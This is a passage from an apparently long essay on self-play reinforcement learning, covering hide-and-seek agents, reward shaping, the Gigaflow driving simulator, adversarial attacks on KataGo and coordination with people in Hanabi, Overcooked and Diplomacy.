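The experiment is also good evidence that designers determine what agents learn. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents in simpler environments. With the full range of randomly placed objects and walls, all six stages appeared. Without the walls, only four appeared. When the researchers also reduced each team to one agent, only two appeared, and the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields. Other details affected the speed of learning. The agents needed far more training when each had its own locks instead of sharing them with its team. Baker and colleagues think the environment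 probably can't produce any strategies beyond the six.

Some of the designers' choices mattered much less. In the food game, the hiders originally lost reward for going near the outer wall after the preparation phase. The researchers tried removing this penalty and also tried applying it throughout the game. The hiders learned to trap the seekers in every case, after about 70 billion steps with the original penalty, 35 billion without it, and 140 billion when it applied throughout. This suggests that the penalty affected how quickly the hiders learned the strategy but had little effect on which strategy they learned.

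The experiment supports both sides, because the designers determined the outcome in one sense but not in another. Box surfing follows from code they wrote, but they didn't want it, expect it or believe it was a good way to play. Human bias requires some such desire, expectation or belief. The designers believed the contest would end with the ramps locked away, and self-play showed that this was false.

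Whether box surfing is a mistake depends on what the simulator is for. It is excellent play in a game defined by its code. If OpenAI had wanted to train real robots to search a building, box surfing would have been useless, because a real robot can't ride a box by pushing on itself. It would also have exposed a false assumption in the simulator, and more training would have made the agents better at exploiting that assumption.

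Self-play did reduce one kind of human input here. Baker and colleagues compared it with a method that rewards a single agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen. This agent moved boxes a great deal when the researchers defined a situation by the boxes' positions alone, but much less when they included everything the agent could observe. The method therefore relied on people to specify which features of the world were interesting, whereas agents in hide-and-seek had a reason to move boxes because it helped them against their opponents.

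### Rewards for winning and rewards for progress

When designers reward only the final result, the program is free to find its own way of winning, but in a long game it may have almost nothing to learn from. Designers often respond with reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps to speed up or steer learning. Their beliefs about good play can enter the program through these added rewards.

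Suppose the designers of a chess program give it 1 for a win and 0 for a draw, then add 0.1 for each pawn's worth of material it captures and subtract the same for material it loses. In some position, the program can either sacrifice its queen, worth nine pawns, to force checkmate, for a total of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, or win two pawns and draw, for 0.2. The program will learn to take the draw. The designers' belief that material is valuable is sensible in general, but because they built it into the reward, the program learns to give up a win here.

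Shaping doesn't have to do this. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of it leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards the program for the change in potential at each step. For a game without discounting, the extra rewards add up to

Σ [Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = Φ(final state) − Φ(first state).

All the terms in between cancel. If every finished game has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(first state), which is the same whatever the program does. In the chess example, the potential could be 0.1 times the program's lead in material. The program loses 0.9 when it gives up the queen, but recovers it when the game ends and the potential returns to zero. Starting from equal material, the sacrifice is correctly worth 1 and the draw 0.

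This proof is about the best possible policy, which real training usually doesn't reach. A potential that reflects human beliefs could still affect which strategies the program discovers first and which it never tries. But the result does show that adding human advice to the reward doesn't have to change the goal.

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program that trained without human replays, used shaping extensively. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters fight for about 45 minutes, each trying to destroy a building in the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes rewards for winning and for results that experienced players generally consider good, such as gaining gold and experience or destroying enemy towers, as well as penalties for dying. The designers set the size of each reward and penalty by hand near the start of the project, using their knowledge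 of the game. They loosely followed the theory of potentials, but their rewards did not meet its conditions, so its guarantee did not apply.

Among the famous game programs, OpenAI Five best supports the argument that self-play moves human bias rather than removing it, because the beliefs behind these rewards are not part of the rules of Dota 2. Under those rules, a team wins only by destroying the main building. The beliefs may all be true, but the program did not have to discover them itself.

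It is harder to say how much the shaping mattered. In a small-scale ablation, OpenAI's researchers removed the intermediate rewards and left only the reward for the game's result. The program still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, though it needed much more experience. This suggests that shaping mainly sped up learning, at least up to a modest level of play. The researchers would have had to repeat the whole training run without shaping to find out whether a full-sized program would have reached professional strength or played in the same style.

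The designers of OpenAI Five also limited the game to 17 of its more than one hundred heroes. This introduced no errors into what the program learned about the smaller game, but it makes the program's victories weaker evidence of skill at the full game. The designers also wrote scripts for certain decisions, such as which items to buy, and these put human opinions about good play into the finished program without any learning. To run a substitution test on the scripts, one could let the network buy its own items and compare the purchases, but this would require more training in a game that already needed an enormous amount.

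### Driving without human examples

Driving has no complete rule book or agreed score. The designers of a self-driving car have to model the road and decide what counts as good driving, and they can get either wrong. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving policy entirely in a simulator called Gigaflow, where the surrounding traffic consisted of copies of the same policy. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in the simulator and used no human driving data.

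The policy set new records on three independent driving benchmarks, some of which replay recorded human traffic. In Gigaflow, the simulator used to train it, the policy averaged more than 17 years of continuous driving between incidents. The benchmark results are more informative, because the policy has adapted to Gigaflow and could drive there for a long time without incident even if the simulator had errors. Other teams built the benchmarks with their own assumptions about roads and vehicles, so a policy that depended on peculiarities of Gigaflow would probably have done badly on them. But the benchmarks are also simulations, and recorded drivers can't react to what the policy does.

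Later papers identify some of the assumptions in these simulators. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps and made all its vehicles respond to the controls in the same way. According to *Pictura* (2026), agents in such fast simulators act on a list of exact facts about the scene that few or no sensors on a real car could supply. A driver that always knows the precise position and speed of every nearby vehicle has no reason to learn caution at a blind corner. The designers made these simplifications so that the simulator could run billions of steps, not to express an opinion about how to drive, but the policy learned to drive under them.

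Researchers can replace these assumptions one at a time. *Pictura* draws the scene from the driver's point of view but leaves out its visual appearance to keep the simulation fast. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) likewise trains a policy directly on images. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) builds simulators from a new city's maps and uses self-play to adapt a policy to that city without recordings of anyone driving there. Each change improves the simulator in one respect, but people still decide which improvements matter.

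### Does randomising a choice remove it?

Gigaflow gives each simulated driver its own randomly drawn reward weights for things such as avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and driving smoothly. People don't pick each driver's weights, but they still choose the distribution from which the weights are drawn.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum,

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ,

where each f measures one aspect of driving and each w is its weight. Suppose also that the designers draw the weight for smoothness evenly between 0 and 2 for every car, but do not tell the network which value it has drawn. The network can't adapt to a number it doesn't know, so the best it can do is to maximise the average. Because R is a sum, its average over the random weights is

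E[R] = E[w₁]f₁ + E[w₂]f₂ + … + E[wₖ]fₖ.

The average weight for smoothness is 1, so randomising the weight gives the same best policy as fixing it at 1.

Varying the reward weights affects what Gigaflow's network learns because the network receives the weights as part of its input. A single network can then learn to drive cautiously with one set of weights and aggressively with another. Each car also trains among neighbours with different priorities, which should make it less dependent on any one style of traffic. Somebody still has to choose a set of weights to use the policy, but they can do so after training, when they can compare how the policy drives with different weights.

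Randomising the weights can also show that their exact values don't matter within a range, if the policy drives equally safely with all of them. This form of the substitution test covers many values in a single training run, but it can't test values outside the range or considerations that nobody included. If no term in the reward concerns ambulances, for example, the policy won't learn from the reward to make way for one, whatever the weights.

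Randomising a human choice widens the range of options but does not remove the choice, although the wider range can matter a great deal. In hide-and-seek, the more varied environments produced six stages of strategy and the least varied produced two. The designers described none of the additional strategies, but they decided how many boxes there could be and whether to include walls. Programs can generate still more varied environments, but people choose those programs.

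*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a recent attempt to build on Gigaflow, describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, for eventual use on the city's streets. Like Gigaflow's policy, they used no human driving data and took their reward weights as inputs. They almost always turned from the correct lane in purpose-built tests, got through junctions without collisions, and changed their driving as intended when the weights changed. However, they performed worse than Gigaflow's policy on two standard benchmarks.

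The researchers traced the gap to several likely causes. The policies collected reward at the stop lines of traffic lights without doing what the designers intended. They also ignored stop signs. A stop sign has no physical effect on a car, so a self-play driver has a reason to obey it only if ignoring it reduces its reward, either directly or because of how the other cars behave. People have to put that part of the task into the environment. Driving in Tartu requires following traffic law, so leaving it out does not free the driver from a human bias.

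The policies also relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, because they trained among copies of themselves, which had every opportunity to learn to give way at the right moment. In chess, assuming that the opponent plays perfectly does no harm, because a position that is safe against the best reply is safe against every other reply. But a driver who counts on everyone else to brake is not safe when someone doesn't. The training environment contained the assumption that real drivers behave like copies of the policy, even though nobody at Tartu believed it. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, correct for this assumption by adding half an hour of recorded human driving.

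## Errors that self-play produces by itself

Training against copies can also cause errors in Go, even though Go players don't cooperate as the copies in the Tartu driving simulation did. A copy has the same parameters as the learner, so it makes the same mistakes.

Suppose a Go network wrongly rates a certain kind of group as safe. In self-play, the side that owns the group leaves it undefended, and the other side, which uses the same network, doesn't attack it. The group survives, its owner often wins, and the final score seems to confirm the network's judgement. Random exploration occasionally produces one good attacking move, but capturing a large group may take many in a row. The error can therefore last through millions of games, leaving a strong program with a blind spot, a class of positions it systematically misjudges.

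### Average error and worst case

Training reduces the network's average error over the positions that occur in its games. If d(s) is the share of training positions that are s, and e(s) is the network's error in that position, the average is

L = Σ d(s) e(s).

In self-play, the network's own moves determine which positions occur, so the distribution d depends on the network. Suppose one position in 10,000 belongs to a blind spot where the network is as wrong as possible, predicting a certain win (+1) in a lost position (−1). The squared error there is 4, but it adds only 0.0004 to the average, so a tiny improvement in ordinary positions lowers the average more than correcting the blind spot would.

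An opponent who can bring about such a position in every game doesn't care how rare it normally is. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, use a standard measure of this weakness, exploitability:

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − u*.

Here u(σ, π) is the average result an opponent σ gets against the program π, and u* is the result when both sides play perfectly. Nobody can calculate the maximum for Go, but any opponent that beats the program gives a lower bound on it.

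There were good reasons to expect a low value. Self-play in Go already trains a program against an opponent that is trying to win. Wang and colleagues also point out that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. In a game like Go, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy. But the proofs assume ideal learning, and a practical program trains on only a tiny fraction of the possible positions.

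Self-play may also lead a learner back to strategies it has already abandoned. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always trains to beat its latest copy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Wang and colleagues found a similar cycle among stronger players: a program that beats top professionals lost to an opponent that loses to amateurs. This is an exception to earlier research, which had argued that real games become less cyclic as players improve.

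### A weak program that beats KataGo

Researchers trained an attacker against KataGo using a procedure like AlphaZero's, except that the attacker played against frozen versions of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its parameters. The attacker's own parameters started out random. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

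The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search. Both players then passed, which ended the game, and KataGo lost under the Tromp–Taylor rules it had trained with. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written restriction on passing. They then trained a new attacker, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training.

The new attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where visits measure how much the program searches. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at that setting. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1, and the attacker plays each colour equally often, then u* is 0 and KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good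 home computer. The same attacker loses to human amateurs.

The attacker wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. In Go, stones of one colour connected along the board's lines form a group, and a player captures a group by filling its last liberty, or adjacent empty point. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The attacker places some stones where KataGo will surround them with a connected ring, then surrounds the ring from the outside. If the ring runs out of liberties before the stones inside it do, the attacker captures all of it.

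A person can see the capture coming and has several moves in which to rescue the ring or capture the stones inside. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. It did not copy this error from people, since it trained on no human games and amateurs handle the position better. Nobody designed it to underestimate the danger either.

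People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in ordinary play Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 after receiving a two-stone head start, and that he wasn't confident he could do it consistently. The two results came from different versions and settings of KataGo, but no plausible difference in settings would explain the eleven-stone gap between them.

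*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) reports a blind spot similar to KataGo's in three other strong Go programs, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Fine Art. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, which is a lot for an attacker that amateurs can beat. The gap between strength and robustness also appears outside Go. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that closely matched programs were 28 points apart when they faced an opponent trained to exploit them, although the researchers trained only one such opponent for each program.

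### Testing whether convolution is to blame

All the vulnerable Go programs whose design is public used convolutional networks, so the designers' choice of architecture was an obvious possible cause. David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed a mechanism in the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, a blog post about the attack. Convolution passes information only between neighbouring points, so the network might learn to count a group's liberties by passing a running total along the group, with each stone adding its own. This works for a line or a branching group, but in a ring the total can keep going round, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times. It might then count eight or twelve liberties for a ring that has four, and evaluate the ring as safe.

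Wu had some evidence for this. When he edited the attacker's positions to break the ring but kept the inner stones surrounded, the misjudgement consistently disappeared. He estimated that large rings in danger of capture occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, so a counting method that failed on them would still work nearly all the time. He was more than 70 per cent confident that convolution and the shortage of examples together explained the problem. He said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better, because nobody he knew had tried one in Go.

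In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a 16-layer transformer. They trained it from its own self-play games with a procedure close to KataGo's, using 563 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). The transformer was weaker than a convolutional program with the same thinking time, but with enough search it reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

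The transformer still had the blind spot. The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits per move. That is a small share, but an opponent this weak should almost never beat a professional-level program. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78 per cent of its games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits per move. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11.

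This substitution test is about as direct as any in the dispute. Tseng and colleagues changed the human choice suspected of causing the error and retrained, but the error remained. A convolutional network may still make the mistake easier to learn, but convolution isn't necessary for it. They conclude that the self-play training process is a likely remaining cause. They suggest that an opponent with the same strength and the same way of reasoning may discourage exploration and leave the program with a method of judging groups that fails on rings. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other architecture would solve the problem, and at one point they describe the possible cause more broadly, as AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general. *Beyond the Board*, their less technical account, adds the strategic nature of Go itself as a possible cause.

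The conclusion about self-play is weaker than the finding about convolution, because the researchers did not vary the training method. A 2025 paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, supplies part of the missing comparison. They trained two networks for full-sized Go on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. One was purely convolutional, and the other alternated convolutional and transformer layers. They tested both on 24 of the attacker's games. The convolutional network had an "attack probability" of 70 per cent, against 24 per cent for the mixed one.

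Imitating people therefore produced the same blind spot. Large rings are rare in human games too, so a network trained on those games has few examples to learn from. Changing the architecture reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The mixed network's mean squared error on ring positions was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. Always guessing 0 would give an error of 1, so the convolutional network was confidently wrong, while the mixed network did about as well as that constant guess.

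A shortage of examples therefore seems to be the common cause, however the shortage arises. Self-play differs in that the program creates the shortage by its own choice of moves. It could play out a million dangerous rings if something in training led it to, while a network that learns from a fixed set of human games can't add any.

KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that uses KataGo to analyse games, reports that the new networks are significantly stronger and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The notice gives no results for rings, and greater strength has not reliably protected networks against this attack.

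### Repairs with positions that people supplied

KataGo's developers responded to the attack by adding human input. Since December 2022, about 0.08 per cent of its self-play games have started from hand-written positions based on the attacker's strategy. Tseng and colleagues report that the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent, as Go players online found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged.

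People supplied only the starting positions for these games. Two copies of KataGo then played the games to the end, and the rules determined the winner. The method adds human knowledge about which positions matter without telling the program how to play them, much as giving a network the nim-sum would help it play Nim. This is hard to call a human bias, because the danger to the ring is a fact about Go.

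The original attacker soon stopped being a threat. A KataGo network released in May 2023, playing without search, won 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games against it, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website of game records. But that attacker had never trained against the repaired program. When the researchers trained new attackers against successive versions of KataGo, they found more weaknesses. The table gives the results from Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues.

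| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because both the attackers and the amount of search changed. But they show that a network with well over a year of this training still lost more than half its games to a suitably trained opponent, even with a lot of search. In one game on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the December 2023 network could have saved its ring as late as move 210, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring at move 217.

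In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives the attacker two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The recapture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier board position, and a group that the attacker had all but lost survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its designers gave the network an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason. More search helps more against this attack than against the ring attacks.

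Wu gives a more favourable account in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He says KataGo now correctly evaluates the "vast majority" of the ring positions it used to get wrong, although he considers the underlying problem unsolved. His account is compatible with the attackers' win rates, because an attacker needs only one kind of ring that KataGo still gets wrong. Rings differ in size, number of liberties and eyes, and what lies inside and outside them, and Wu doubts anyone can supply examples of every combination.

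Tseng and colleagues also tried to automate the repair. Their method made KataGo harder to attack, but attackers could still beat it. For nine rounds, they alternated between training a new attacker and training KataGo against it, so people no longer had to write positions by hand. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker. The final version beat all the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker, which trained against that version, won 42 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits. A separately trained attacker used less than 5 per cent as much computation as the defender and won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

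### More varied opponents

Many researchers who study games with several learners wouldn't find these failures surprising. In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, one of the researchers behind the attack mentions the view that simple self-play's failure to produce unexploitable play is textbook material. On this view, the failures come from training a program against a single copy of itself, and better methods exist.

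Some methods train a population of different agents. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) calculates how to mix the agents so that the mixture is hard for any of them to beat. It then trains a new agent to beat that mixture, adds it to the population and repeats. DeepMind used a related method to train AlphaStar, in a league that included agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. If one member of the population discovered the ring attack, the rest would have to learn to defend against it.

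Other methods aim directly at an equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimisation tracks how much better each rejected action would have done, and has produced programs that beat professional poker players. DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, also learns by self-play. It adjusts the reward to discourage sudden departures from a reference strategy, and updates that reference over time, so that learning settles towards an equilibrium instead of cycling between strategies. Stratego's game tree is about 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's, so a large game tree alone doesn't rule the approach out.

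Both research teams recommend trying such methods, but neither tested them on Go. Varied opponents may help more than a guarantee against circling. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo's main problem was kinds of ring it hadn't met, not forgetting old defences, since each version could generally beat all the earlier attackers. An equilibrium-seeking method would have the same problem if its own play rarely produced such rings.

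Finding varied attacks takes a lot of computation. In that experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender, and Tseng and colleagues consider this the main obstacle. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two methods that might help. MADRID searches for diverse situations in which an already trained agent fails, without training an attacker. MAESTRO varies the opponent and the environment together during training, because a weakness may appear only with a particular combination of the two. Applying this to Go would mean automatically choosing new starting positions along with new opponents, which KataGo's developers and users have so far done largely by hand.

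### Whether people have similar blind spots

A defender of self-play can fairly object that the attacker played an enormous number of games against a version of KataGo that couldn't learn from its defeats. Nobody has tested a human champion that way. Professional players' improvement after 2016 suggests that they had systematic weaknesses before then, and an opponent with unlimited access to a frozen copy of one of them might find a weakness as serious as KataGo's.

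In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, one participant compares the attack to ordinary chess preparation, in which a player uses a computer to find a flaw in an opponent's favourite opening. The participant also doubts that a weak player could exploit any flaw in the play of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, the way the attacker exploits KataGo. That seems plausible, but it is a guess because nobody can run the experiment.

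Rings also confuse people at first. Wu tells Go Magic that human players often misjudge a related shape called the two-headed dragon, a looped group whose eyes look false but keep it alive. They usually understand it after an explanation or a few examples, and can then apply the idea to rings of other sizes. KataGo trained on thousands of games that started from prepared positions and still failed on variations that look trivial to a person. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting a program keep learning while an attacker probes it, which would give it some of the human player's ability to adapt. But the program would still have to generalise from one ring to the next, which KataGo has so far done poorly.

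## Games and tasks that depend on human conventions

KataGo's mistakes with rings are mistakes under the rules of Go, so anyone who knows the rules can prove them. An agent that has to work with people can play well by the rules and still fail, because people rely on conventions. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if the others use it too. Self-play leaves out human conventions along with other human habits, and some tasks can't be done well without those conventions.

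### Why two-player zero-sum games are special

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game may have many Nash equilibria, but it makes no difference to the result which one self-play finds. Let u(σ, τ) be the first player's average result when the first player uses σ and the second uses τ. If (σ, τ) and (σ′, τ′) are both equilibria, then

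u(σ, τ) ≥ u(σ′, τ) ≥ u(σ′, τ′).

The left-hand step holds because the first player can't gain by switching from σ to σ′. The right-hand step holds because the second player, who wants u to be low, can't lower it by switching from τ′ to τ. Swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse inequality, so their values are equal.

Since τ is the best reply to σ, the first player gets at least u(σ, τ) by playing σ against any opponent, whatever that opponent's habits.

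In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) suggest that self-play programs can beat human experts the first time they play them because the programs plan for the worst and gain when the human makes a mistake. In their example of a competitive game, the program expects 3 points but gets 7 after the human's mistake. In a matching game with a shared reward, the program expects its partner to help it to 8 points, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1.

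### Two drivers on an unmarked road

Suppose two drivers approach each other on a road with no markings. Each keeps left or right, and both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. "Both keep left" and "both keep right" are equilibria with the maximum score, so the reward contains no information about which one local drivers use. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection.

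A self-play agent that keeps left with probability p scores p² + (1 − p)² on average with its copy. If it starts at p = 0.5, both sides are equally good. Sooner or later, chance moves p to, say, 0.51. Keeping left then scores 0.51 on average and keeping right 0.49, so training raises p. This increases the advantage of keeping left, and p continues to rise until the agent always keeps left. Chance is equally likely to move p below 0.5, in which case the agent learns to always keep right. Either way, the finished agent scores 1 with itself. Where people keep left, half of training runs produce an agent that scores 1 with them, and the other half produce one that scores 0.

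Longer training or a bigger network won't help, because the agent already has a perfect score. It lacks one bit of information, which any local driver could supply. With ten independent conventions of this kind, only about one training run in a thousand would match people on all of them. Language is a more extreme case. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that agents trained from scratch in a game with free-form messages would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

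Whether a convention counts as a human bias depends on who else is involved in the task. Nothing about roads or cars favours the left, but a self-driving car on British roads has to keep left because other drivers do. It wouldn't need to on a closed track shared only with copies of itself.

### Hanabi and other-play

In the card game Hanabi, the players work together to build five stacks of cards, one of each colour, for up to 25 points. They can see one another's cards but not their own. A player can use up a hint to point out, for example, all of a partner's blue cards. If someone plays a card out of order, the team loses a life, and losing three lives ends the game. Hints are scarce, so it helps to give them extra meanings.

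Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that self-play agents invent their own meanings for hints. In one pairing of agents trained separately by the same method, one agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

To discourage arbitrary codes, they devised other-play. Ordinary self-play looks for the policy π with the highest average score J(π, π) when paired with itself. Other-play instead maximises

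E[ J(π, φ(π)) ],

where φ is a relabelling of the game, drawn at random, that leaves the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the names of the colours. There are 5! = 120 ways to do this, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes. If "blue" means "discard your first card" to one player, the partner may see that hint as "red", so the code stops working and training abandons it.

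The same effect appears in a simpler game, where two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, scores 1 with itself, and matches a separately trained agent about one time in nine. An agent trained by other-play picks the tenth lever, because it is the only one the agents can tell apart from the rest.

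Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents by each method, using four network architectures and three random starting points per architecture. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their cards was playable, an extra task that earlier researchers had designed for Hanabi.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
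| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods perform equally well until the agents change partners. Card prediction alone improved cooperation between strangers slightly more than other-play alone, so a designer's decision about what the network should predict had a large effect on the conventions it learned. Architecture also mattered, since other-play agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with one another, while those with more complicated networks developed differing strategies. These results support the claim that design choices shape what agents learn through self-play, although the rules of Hanabi, rather than anyone's opinion, determine whether a card is playable.

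Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a leading self-play bot from earlier work. With the other-play bot, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85 per cent. Two different people played each of the 20 decks, one with each bot, and the other-play bot scored higher on 15.

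The self-play bot in this test averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, unlike the self-play bots that averaged 2.52 with strangers. People still found it hard to play with, so agents that are trained separately can agree with each other without agreeing with people. The other-play bot also did not clearly improve on human design, since a bot that programmers wrote by hand with people in mind averaged about 15 in a separate experiment.

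### Can an agent coordinate with people without human data?

Other-play is the best evidence that agents can learn to coordinate with people without human examples, since it used none and people played much better with the agents it trained. But its designers had to state the game's symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding a game's symmetries automatically is computationally hard. In Hanabi, the symmetries follow from the rules, so stating them adds human input but no human bias.

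Cui and colleagues avoid the need for symmetries by using k-level reasoning, in which each agent learns the best response to the agent one level below it, starting from a very simple player. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this, but their agents scored only one or two points with unfamiliar partners. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and got results competitive with other methods, including when their agents were paired with a bot that imitates human play.

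Neither approach can discover an arbitrary human choice. In the two-driver game, left and right are symmetrical, so other-play swaps them at random for one of the drivers. The partner then keeps left half the time, and the agent averages 0.5 whatever it does. Other-play does well in Hanabi because the game offers ways to cooperate that don't depend on an arbitrary choice between colours. Even there, it allowed some odd codes. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

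### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues used a more direct method, training an agent to work with a model of people. They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about cooks in a shared kitchen. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points, as many times as they can.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people on each of five kitchen layouts. They trained one network to imitate the players in half of these games, and a second network, used for testing, to imitate the players in the other half. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning, starting with self-play and gradually moving to the first imitator as its partner. They compared this agent with agents trained by self-play alone and with agents trained in a population.

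The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with the test imitator, they struggled to match even an agent that only copied people. The agent trained with a human model did much better.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model earned more than the other agents on three layouts and about as much as the better of them on the last two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the imitator could not do.

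One of those habits closely resembles the two-driver problem. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the players have to go round in the same direction to avoid blocking each other. Self-play agents usually stuck to one direction for a given part of the task and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. People had no fixed preference, so no single convention would have been right. The agent trained with the human model tended to adapt to the direction its partner chose.

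Training with the imitator may have helped because it acted more randomly than a self-play agent and so exposed the agent to more situations, rather than because its behaviour was human. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training in a population was also supposed to make agents more robust and didn't solve the problem. But they accept that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

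Later work tested this idea by varying the partners more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi, an agent trained on a diverse set of conventions, beat the average of 3.25 that people scored with an expert human partner, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045).

However, a varied pool of training partners can still leave out human preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent that had trained with a varied pool put onions in the tomato soup anyway, which made it worthless. The partners in its pool followed different conventions for making the most rewarding soup, but none preferred a different soup. Designers can add such partners, but they first have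 to think of the preferences people might have.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. All players give their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to work out each other's intentions from the moves. The game is zero-sum overall, but two players can both gain at the expense of a third, so the reasoning about two-player games doesn't apply.

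Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games or reward shaping. They did this for both the full game and a two-player version with the same map and nearly the same rules. In the two-player version, DORA played 26 games against top human players and averaged 78 per cent of the points, after an adjustment for luck. In the full game, the researchers tested one agent against six copies of another, so equal players would each score 14.3 per cent.

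| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA from the first run | 3.2% |
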